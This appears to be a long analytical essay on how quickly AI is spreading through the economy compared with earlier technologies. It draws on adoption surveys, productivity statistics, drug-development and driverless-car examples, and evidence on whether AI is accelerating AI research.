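Recent results suggest that panels have been too cautious about AI's abilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take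 a person 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had measured an Anthropic model at 3.1 hours.

A forecaster could fix these errors about what AI can do and still be wrong about how the economy will respond, but people may disagree less about the response. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US adults and staff at Anthropic, where the study was done. Among staff, 91 percent expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. People who give very different weights to a growth break may therefore disagree mainly about AI's abilities. However, the study covered expectations about unemployment, not growth, and Anthropic's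 staff have an interest in AI's success.

Forecasters could also ask AI for the weights. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well AI does on other kinds. A weight on a growth break would be hard to check, because collecting enough outcomes would take decades.

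Whatever the starting weights, forecasters can agree in advance how evidence should change them. Suppose they give a clear rise in productivity growth by 2029 a 20 percent chance if AI resembles electricity, 60 percent if it resembles information technology, 5 percent if it is a fad and 90 percent if it causes a growth break. If the rise happens, they multiply each weight by its percentage and rescale the results to add up to 100. The weight on information technology then goes from 40 to 64 percent, the growth break goes from 5 to 12 percent, and the mean boost becomes 1.94 points. If the rise doesn't happen, they multiply by the chance of no rise instead, and the growth break falls to less than 1 percent and the mean boost to 0.54 points.

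The 90 percent figure is the most open to dispute. Someone who trusts Hanson's model, in which a new growth mode is hard to see at first, would choose a much lower figure, and flat productivity in 2029 would barely change their mind.

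## Whether AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies

Forecasters can start adjusting weights like these before 2029, because economists already publish figures on how many people use AI, how much of their working time involves it, and what has happened to jobs and output since it arrived. People have taken up AI faster than they took up the PC or the internet. But only a small part of working time involves it so far, and its effect on national output is so small that economists disagree about whether they can detect it.

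### Two centuries of adoption lags

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) provides the best long-run benchmark. It covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimates the adoption lag for each country, which is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival there.

Records often don't show when a technology first arrived in a country, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of later data, such as the number of telephones in use or the tonnes of steel produced. In their model, the first few versions of a technology that a country adopts raise productivity a lot, and each further version adds less. The curve of use over time therefore rises steeply at first and then flattens. A country whose curve is still bending when another's has nearly straightened got the technology later. A country that simply uses less of the technology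 has a lower curve with the same bend, so Comin and Hobijn could distinguish light use from late arrival.

The average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival was 45 years in Comin and Hobijn (2010) and 47 years in the earlier working paper. The average is a poor guide to any single technology, because the lags had a standard deviation of 39 years. Newer technologies arrived sooner after their invention than older ones throughout the two centuries, including long before computers existed. Given that trend, a forecaster would expect a technology invented today to arrive quickly, so AI is unusual only if it arrives even sooner than the trend implies.

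AI may well be spreading faster than earlier technologies, but the answer depends on what counts as its invention. If it is ChatGPT, the lag between invention and first use was close to zero in most countries, because anyone with an internet connection could open it soon after its release in November 2022. But researchers built the first artificial neural networks in the 1950s, and AI took longer than the average technology if the lag is measured from then.

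Arrival is also a poor measure of how much people go on to use a technology. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri extended the method to 25 technologies and 139 countries and estimated intensity of use separately from the lag. Poorer countries have been getting new technologies sooner and sooner, but for most of the period they fell further behind in how intensively they used them. In *technologies and their diffusion* (2018), the blogger gulzar05 quotes a passage from their research that puts average intensity in non-Western countries at 47 percent of the Western level. *How do new technologies diffuse*, which covers 31 technologies, finds a similar 53 percent for developing economies.

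AI already shows a gap of this kind among rich countries. Workers in Paris and Chicago can use much the same models, but *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds much higher adoption in the United States than in Europe. Part of the gap reflects differences in each country's mix of workers and firms. Adoption is also closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage staff to use AI.

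### The race to 100 million users

A popular chart ranks inventions by how long they took to reach 100 million users. The telephone took 75 years, Instagram two and a half years, TikTok nine months and ChatGPT two months, according to an early 2023 estimate by UBS analysts. Much of the difference comes from the chart's counting method.

When the Bell company began selling telephones in 1877, fewer than 50 million people lived in the United States, so the telephone could not have reached 100 million users there even if every American had owned one. A website launched in 1995 faced the same limit, because fewer than 50 million people in the world were online. By the time ChatGPT launched, more than five billion people were online, and 100 million users were about 2 percent of them.

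The start dates don't match either. The telephone's 75 years start around its invention, while ChatGPT's two months start at the launch of a finished product. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. If AI's count started then, it would be more than five years.

Finally, counts of telephone customers and ChatGPT users aren't directly comparable. A telephone customer paid for a line that a whole household might share, while a ChatGPT user may have opened a free web page once. People who sign up may also soon stop using a product. Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, gained 100 million sign-ups in five days in July 2023, about 12 times as fast as ChatGPT, but within weeks Mark Zuckerberg said that more than half of those people had stopped using it.

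### The PC and the internet at the same age

A fairer test compares the share of people in one country who use each technology the same number of years after its launch. Bick, Blandin and Deming made this comparison for the United States in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), using a nationally representative survey. They counted years from each technology's first mass-market product, which for the PC was IBM's 1981 machine. By late 2024, 45 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, and 27 percent of workers had used it for work in the previous week. Generative AI had spread faster overall than the PC or the internet, but at work it had spread only as fast as the PC.

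Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) report in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* that the share of adults using generative AI had risen to 54.6 percent by August 2025. At about the same age, the internet had reached roughly 30 percent of adults and the PC 20 percent.

AI has since pulled ahead of the PC at work as well. The same survey asks workers whether they use generative AI for their job. The share who do rose from 33.3 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026), a series in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's public database. David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger found in *Computing Inequality* (1998) that about 25 percent of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, 37 percent in 1989 and 47 percent in 1993. Generative AI took about three and a half years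 to reach a share that computers reached more than 11 years after the IBM PC. The 1984 figure also includes people at mainframe terminals, which makes the PC look faster than it was. On the other hand, employers had to buy each PC, while workers can try AI on a computer they already have.

Intensity of use is much lower. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives these figures from the survey:

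| | Q3 2024 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours in which it helped | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all work hours it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

If the weekly users account for all the AI-assisted hours and work a 40-hour week, each uses AI for a little over six hours a week on average and saves a little over two. Those savings are the workers' own estimates. The 1980s figures count computer users, not hours of use, so they don't show whether early PC users relied on their machines more than these workers rely on AI.

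Low intensity of use is common even in jobs where AI is useful. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed each worker the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which they did and which they did with AI. More than 20 percent of workers use AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70 percent use it in only one out of six. AI use doesn't exceed 70 percent for any single task. People who do nearly identical work differ a great deal in whether they use AI for it.

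This leaves plenty of room for growth. Experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks, which suggests that people learn it for one obvious purpose and then try it on others. But people who enjoy new software may simply have started earlier and used it for more tasks.

### Why surveys of firms give lower numbers

The Census Bureau surveys businesses, and the share that use AI is less than half the share of workers who say they do. From December 2025 to May 2026, between 17 and 20 percent of American firms used AI, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed reports just over 21 percent for the second quarter of 2026, when 45 percent of workers said they used it.

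Most of the gap comes from what each survey counts. If a town has nine shops with four workers each and a factory with 64, and only the factory uses AI, then 10 percent of the town's firms use AI, but 64 percent of its workers have an employer that does. Large American firms do use AI more than small ones. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* shows that in August 2026 the share using AI ranged from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but the share was 32 percent when each firm was weighted by its number of workers.

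That is still below the 41 percent of workers who used generative AI in November 2025. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares this figure with the one for firms. Even if every employee of an AI-using firm used it, about 9 percent of workers would have to be using AI at employers that report no use. Some probably use personal accounts without telling anyone. The surveys also cover different people, since the Census Bureau leaves out government offices and people who work alone. In addition, the Bureau asks only about the previous two weeks.

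Neither number measures how much a firm relies on AI, since a firm with just one user can answer yes. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* reports that 34 percent of businesses surveyed in and around Missouri in May said a small share of their employees used AI tools regularly.

In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function, according to an April note from the Federal Reserve (2026). Joining the two series therefore overstates growth in AI use.

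Surveys of workers also give different results. In a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees in February 2026, half said they used AI at work at least occasionally, but only 28 percent used it daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. Bick and colleagues found 39 percent using it weekly a few months later. They recruit people who take online surveys for money and may be quicker to try new software, although their results on ChatGPT use match those of other surveys. Even 28 percent would put AI slightly ahead of computers in 1984.

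### What AI companies count

AI companies publish much larger numbers, and each company chooses its own unit. OpenAI counts weekly users of ChatGPT, while Google's billion users of AI Mode include people who came to its search engine for an ordinary search. In October, Fortune reported Zuckerberg saying that over 10 million people had used Meta's Muse, which could include people who tried it only once. Adding these figures would count many people two or three times, and none of the figures separates use for work from use for homework or cooking.

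The companies also publish studies of what people ask their chatbots to do, but the results depend heavily on how they classify the chats. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft and found that no two of the four sources correlated above 0.4. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations fall under "edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4 percent of workers have an occupation that officially includes that task. A lawyer who edits a contract is drafting a legal document, but software that classifies the chat without information about the user's job labels it as editing. Chat logs also exclude people who don't use AI, so researchers can't calculate an adoption rate from them.

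### Changes in the mix of jobs

The Budget Lab at Yale University has compared AI's effect on jobs with what followed computers and the internet. It uses an index of how far the mix of occupations has moved since a starting date. Suppose an economy has only clerks, nurses and builders, and their shares of employment go from 50, 30 and 20 percent to 46, 31 and 23. The changes, whether up or down, add up to eight points. The index is half of that, 4 percent, which is the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix.

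In 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the researchers found that the mix had changed only slightly faster than in the earlier periods. They explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* that the change had begun before ChatGPT existed. They concluded that AI's course so far looked more like Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" than *AI 2027*. The lab's update of October 14, 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

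In *AI and jobs*, Friedman says the real problem is that AI may have changed work in ways that the usual statistics, including this index, can't capture. An accountant who now spends half the day checking a model's output is still counted as an accountant. This is a fair criticism of the index as a measure of how work has changed, but the index should still detect mass replacement, because there would be fewer accountants if companies were replacing them with software on a large scale.

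It could miss a change that affects one age group, such as the relative fall in young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) estimate this relative fall at 19 percent in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. It has grown steadily since they first reported it, but they find no similar fall among experienced workers and no widespread job losses.

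Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This can be true alongside the payroll study's result, because an employer can hire fewer junior programmers without dismissing anyone, and the graduates it turns away may take other work. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, likewise suggest that AI's effect may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment. The payroll study can't rule out other reasons why companies that employ many programmers cut back on juniors.

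### Productivity since ChatGPT

The latest US productivity figures can support either optimism or scepticism. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), faster than the average for the boom of 1996 to 2003. But growth over the year to that quarter was 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so the other three quarters must have averaged an annual rate of only about 1.6 percent.

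The economist Jason Furman, a former White House adviser, thinks AI has had a small effect on productivity so far. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") (Feng, 2026) reports that in July he credited AI with perhaps half a percentage point of productivity growth in total since 2019. Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have become less productive for now because they pay people to work out how to use AI, as the J-curve predicts. Most haven't used it on a large scale. Perhaps 10 percent have found ways to gain a lot from it, and he expects others to follow, which could raise growth from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), published in November, he still calls the signs of higher productivity debatable.

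Others think the recent pickup in productivity growth can be explained without AI. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think it probably has causes that predate generative AI. Furman's figures are consistent with this, since he puts average growth since the end of 2019 at 2.1 percent, the same as in the latest year. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, prefers a San Francisco Fed measure that adjusts for workers and machines being used more intensively in good times. That measure grew only 0.2 percent over the year to the end of 2025, compared with 1.8 percent for the headline measure.

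The survey of workers gives a rough check on these claims. The share of hours saved rose by 0.6 percentage points in a little under two years. If workers had turned all the saved time into extra output, AI would have added about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth. The effect would be smaller if they spent some of that time on longer breaks, as they may have. It would be larger if AI also led to new products or better work, which the survey doesn't measure.

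A third of a point is too small to find in national data this soon. Even the full-point increase Furman hopes for would take years to confirm. If growth typically strays from its trend by 1.3 points in a given year, a four-year average would still be off by about 0.65 points, and economists would need roughly seven years of data to clearly distinguish a one-point rise from normal variation.

### Growth scenarios and the late 1990s

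Larger economic effects would show up sooner. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle discusses three scenarios from Anthropic in which the economy grows by 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent a year. She compares them with the late 1990s, when the internet added about one percentage point to US growth, bringing it to around 5 percent. She likens the extreme scenario to China's growth over a quarter of a century.

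The middle scenario's 5.4 percent growth would be harder to achieve now than similar growth was in the dot-com years, when the total hours Americans worked were also growing by roughly 2 percent a year. If hours now grow by half a percent a year, productivity would have to rise by almost 5 percent a year, compared with 3.15 percent during the computer boom. The extreme scenario goes far beyond China's growth of nearly 10 percent a year in its fastest decades. At China's rate, an economy becomes about 11 times larger after 25 years, while at 15.4 percent it would become 36 times larger.

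Productivity growth, at 2.1 percent, is currently closest to the modest scenario. Coyle doubts that AI alone will drive growth, because growth depends on what people want as well as on what machines can do. She notes that electricity generation is only about 2 percent of the British economy today, although hardly anything would run without it. AI companies' share of output is therefore a poor measure of how far AI has spread.

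### Which measures favour which view

| Measure | AI now | Earlier technologies | View it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults who use it | 55% after about 3 years | Internet 30%, PC 20% | Fast |
| Workers who use it | 45% after 3.5 years | Computers 25%, three years after the IBM PC | Fast |
| Share of work hours | 6.3% | No matching figure | Slow so far |
| Mix of occupations | Slightly faster change, which began before ChatGPT | Similar change after computers and the internet | Slow |
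| Young workers in exposed jobs | 19% behind their peers | No matching figure | Too early to tell |
| Productivity growth | 2.1% over the past year | 1.5% before 1996, 3.15% after | Too early to tell |

The findings that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies are all about who has started using it. People who compare AI with electricity can accept these findings, because they expect the large gains to come much later. Weak productivity growth is also little evidence against the view that AI is spreading faster, since output per hour was still growing slowly when the PC was the same age.

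The share of working hours in which people use AI is the most useful series to watch, because it must rise a long way before AI can change the whole economy. It has grown by about 1.3 percentage points, or 28 percent, a year since 2024. It will reach a fifth of all work hours in 2037 if it keeps adding the same number of points each year, or in early 2031 if it keeps growing by the same percentage. We can't tell from history which to expect. The S-curve describes how many people adopt a technology, and Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that it no longer fits once researchers also measure how much people use the technology. By spring 2027 the two paths will be half a point apart, at 7.6 and 8.1 percent, too close for a survey of about 5,000 people to distinguish. By spring 2029 they will be at about 10 and 13 percent.

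## Whether AI can remove the delays that slowed earlier technologies

Factory owners had to work out for themselves how to reorganise around electric motors, but AI may be able to do part of that work for the firms that adopt it. Firms can use AI to write the software that connects it to their records and to draft new staff procedures, and AI developers can use it to help build the next model. If AI does such work well, firms may need much less time to reorganise than the factory owners did.

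Other delays have little to do with how fast anyone can think or write. Doctors have to watch patients for months to learn whether a drug helps them, builders have to put up power stations, and legislators have to agree on new laws. People who expect fast change and those who expect slow change disagree about how much these steps will hold AI back.

### How cautious the adopters are

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, summer 2025), Scott Alexander and colleagues on the *AI 2027* team replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow change.

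Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They think safety is a major reason, because developers can't foresee every way a complex model will fail. For example, a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, which sells medical records software, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

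Alexander and colleagues answered that the most aggressive adopters will determine the pace. They cited one study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Much of this adoption happened without any decision by a hospital or law firm. Companies are not always careful either. In July 2025 the social network X released an update to its chatbot that led it to call itself "MechaHitler", and millions of people kept using it afterwards.

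Each side is right about a different stage of diffusion. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan has adopted AI, but the hospital's staffing, billing and liability rules stay the same. Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out that people used AI for only a small share of their working hours. Alexander and colleagues replied that hours are a poor measure of importance, since a government official could get a tariff policy from one conversation with AI. That is true of a few important decisions, but most of an economy's output comes from the work that takes up most of people's working hours.

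Alexander and colleagues also argued that three groups of adopters matter most: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies know how to use their own models, and few rules stop them from doing so. If those models become capable enough, the companies could use them to overcome other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy. Alexander's group conceded that AI faces more barriers where firms would have to build robots and refit factories.

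The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra drew a similar distinction in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan. The most cautious hospitals and courts can delay AI taking over every job, but not its first dangerous use by someone else. Narayanan expected AI's effects on the rest of the world to be gradual whatever happened inside AI companies.

### Learning to drive and proving it

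Narayanan and Kapoor also cite self-driving cars, which had to learn on real roads, where mistakes have serious consequences. In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Newman contrasts them with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. AlphaZero could lose any number of games without harming anyone, but Waymo had to try its software on real streets, where things happened that its engineers hadn't expected, as when its cars once crowded into a parking lot in the middle of the night and kept honking at each other.

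Driverless cars took two decades to develop and deploy. In 2004 the US Defense Department's research agency offered a prize for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert, and the best entrant travelled just over seven. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, but began offering them on freeways only in November 2025. Ridership eventually grew quickly, from a reported 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025.

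Alexander and colleagues replied that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, sometimes after only 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. In their view, it is possible to learn quickly in the real world, and AI is slow because it needs far more data than people do. They see no reason why it should always need so much. The comparison slightly overstates how quickly teenagers learn, since they have already spent 16 years learning how objects and people move, but a future AI could also start with a good deal of general knowledge.

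Learning to drive is only half of the problem, though, because a company also has to prove that its cars are safe. American roads have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a driverless fleet were exactly that dangerous. Its chance of covering 275 million miles without a death would be

exp(−1.09 × 2.75) ≈ 0.05.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about twelve and a half years.

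An AI that learned to drive in an afternoon would still need to drive the same number of miles to show that it was safe. A fleet of 2,500 cars could cover them in six months. Companies can also get some evidence sooner from injuries, which are more common than deaths. The delay therefore shrinks as the fleet grows, which may help explain why Waymo's growth came late and then fast.

Political resistance to a technology can continue after the technical problem is solved. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers but that people still resist them. They cite bans on AI legal advice as another example. Better software may eventually help overcome such resistance, but it can't do so on its own.

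### A drug that AI found

Drug development shows which delays AI can remove. Steven Paul and colleagues estimated in *How to Improve R&D Productivity* (2010) that a typical drug takes 13.5 years to develop. Researchers spend 4.5 years finding and refining a molecule and another year testing it in the laboratory and in animals. The remaining eight years go to trials in people and regulatory approval.

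Rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, is further along than any other drug that generative AI helped find. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. It announced the molecule in February 2021, about 18 months after starting work, and began testing it in people that November. Results from a trial with 71 patients appeared in June 2025. The first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, received the drug on September 9, 2026, according to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

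That would put approval in late 2029 or 2030, ten or eleven years after the work began. AI seems to have cut about three years from the search for a molecule. If it had found the molecule on the first day, the company would have saved only another 18 months.

AI could still help a great deal by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. Paul and colleagues estimate that 34 percent of drugs pass Phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works, and that 64 percent of those reach patients. That means about 22 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 2 reach patients. If AI doubled the Phase 2 success rate, about 43 would, although no single trial would be shorter. The early evidence is mixed. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (2024) that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety.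 This is well above the usual rate, but about 40 percent passed Phase 2, which is close to normal. The sample was small.

Trials can also be much faster when governments want them to be. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Companies ran stages of testing in parallel, governments paid for doses in advance, and the virus spread so quickly that researchers soon had enough infections to compare the vaccine and placebo groups. Only some of this applies to other diseases. A trial that measures how patients' lungs change over a year takes at least a year. Kapoor and colleagues want to study what prevents developers from replacing some tests with computer simulations. Better AI might shorten trials directly through such replacements.

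### How fast AI research is going

AI research faces fewer obstacles of this kind, because researchers can often test an idea on a computer within hours, without recruiting patients or getting a regulator's approval. Alexander and colleagues therefore consider it the most important case, since faster AI research could produce systems able to tackle the other delays.

Narayanan and Kapoor were sceptical, observing that AI researchers crowd into popular ideas and that one network design, the transformer, had dominated the field for most of a decade. They expected AI's share of the work to rise gradually, without a sudden moment of self-improvement. Alexander and colleagues agreed that their own forecast has no sudden jump, but replied that continuous change can still be far too fast, just as a continuous slope can be far too steep to ski down. The useful question is therefore how fast research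 is speeding up.

The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR accepts no payment for such work (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

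METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Without AI's help, progress would then be about 1.2 times its old rate. Estimates of the overall acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on the benchmarks and methods used, and METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

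AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI's own help. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. METR likewise thinks other causes probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025.

If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because researchers find better methods and because companies train them with more computing power. If each normally supplies half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Researchers also need computing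 power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that this computing power matters as much as their labour, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, and tripling that pace takes 3² = 9 times as much labour.

Cotra allows for a range of four to nine, then settles on about ten because each discovery is harder to make than the last. The result depends heavily on using the square root of labour, which is an exponent of 0.5. With an exponent of 0.7, tripling the pace would take about five times as much labour, and with an exponent of 0.3 it would take 39 times as much.

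Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure, but people are bad at judging this. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster, but their tasks took 19 percent longer with it. A newer pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids self-reports. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the other group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

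### Checkable and open-ended research

Most of this evidence concerns work that a computer can score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tried to isolate a more human skill, choosing which experiments to run. It used eight new research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The AI under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carried out the experiments. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, without AI help in design or interpretation, and the best human attempt at each task became the standard.

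Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best experts' scores with 2.3 times less computing time. The 95 percent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage could be small. The models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has kept doubling only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

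Agents did much worse at open-ended research in the CRUX evaluation. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and rejected both without hesitation.

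The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their judgment was poor. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and made no major changes of direction afterwards. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who helped run the study, had already argued publicly that change would be slow. But the agents also rejected the papers in every round of their own reviews, and a run on one of the questions with an OpenAI model failed in nearly the same ways. Some of the contrast with TasteVal may come from the difference in models, since Opus 4.8 is older than Opus 5.5.

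Newer models don't seem to have closed the gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's tests in November and included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models picked the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another researcher and 50 percent for a coin toss. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written proposals with the papers that researchers went on to publish. The AI proposals matched the papers on broad directions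 but were far behind on concrete approaches.

The two sets of results are compatible. When a program can score every attempt, an AI can try thousands of variations and keep the best, and developers can train it on the scores. A scientist with an open question has to decide what would count as an answer and may wait months to learn whether that choice was a good one, so an AI has much less feedback to learn from.

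Judgment could also limit how much AI speeds up research as a whole. If it takes 20 percent of a researcher's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the researcher works at most five times as fast. For Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speedup to hold, judgment would have to take no more than 10 percent of the time, or AI would have to help with judgment too. If experiments become easy to run, they could also partly replace judgment, because a researcher who can test every idea has less need to guess which one is best.

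### What both sides signed in November 2025

The two camps had already tried to find out where their forecasts differ. Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three *AI 2027* authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft. The two camps agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) arrived. They defined this as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything those people do, but faster and more cheaply.

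They also agreed on a surprising amount about the years to 2029.

| Joint forecast | State of things in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks, possibly on all the main ones by 2027 or 2028 | On course: METR has had to add much longer tasks to its tests |
| Before strong AGI, AI will speed up AI research, but not dramatically | Doubtful: Cotra thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, a doubling |
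| In early 2029, AI will still be unable to discover new science independently | Already wrong for mathematics, where AI has proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians |
| In early 2029, people will still do most jobs | True so far |
| At the end of 2029, AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight | Too early to tell |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | The *AI 2027* side has changed its mind |

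The forecasts that look least accurate are about research, and those that have held up are about work and daily life. This pattern fits Narayanan and Kapoor's theory, but it also fits Alexander and colleagues' scenario, in which AI transforms AI companies first.

Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in the statement that their view will have failed if strong AGI arrives and people put it to use within the next decade. They doubt this will happen, because they think developers can't build such a system in a laboratory and would need long experience of using it in the world. Narayanan told Cotra that evidence against this would include skills from games and simulations carrying over to messy real tasks. It would also include AI companies letting their systems manage teams and spend large sums, which he said would substantially change his views.

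### Forecasters move their dates

METR's report surprised many specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). In February, Thomas Kwa of METR had used a simple model to predict that AI would do 99 percent of AI research by around 2032.

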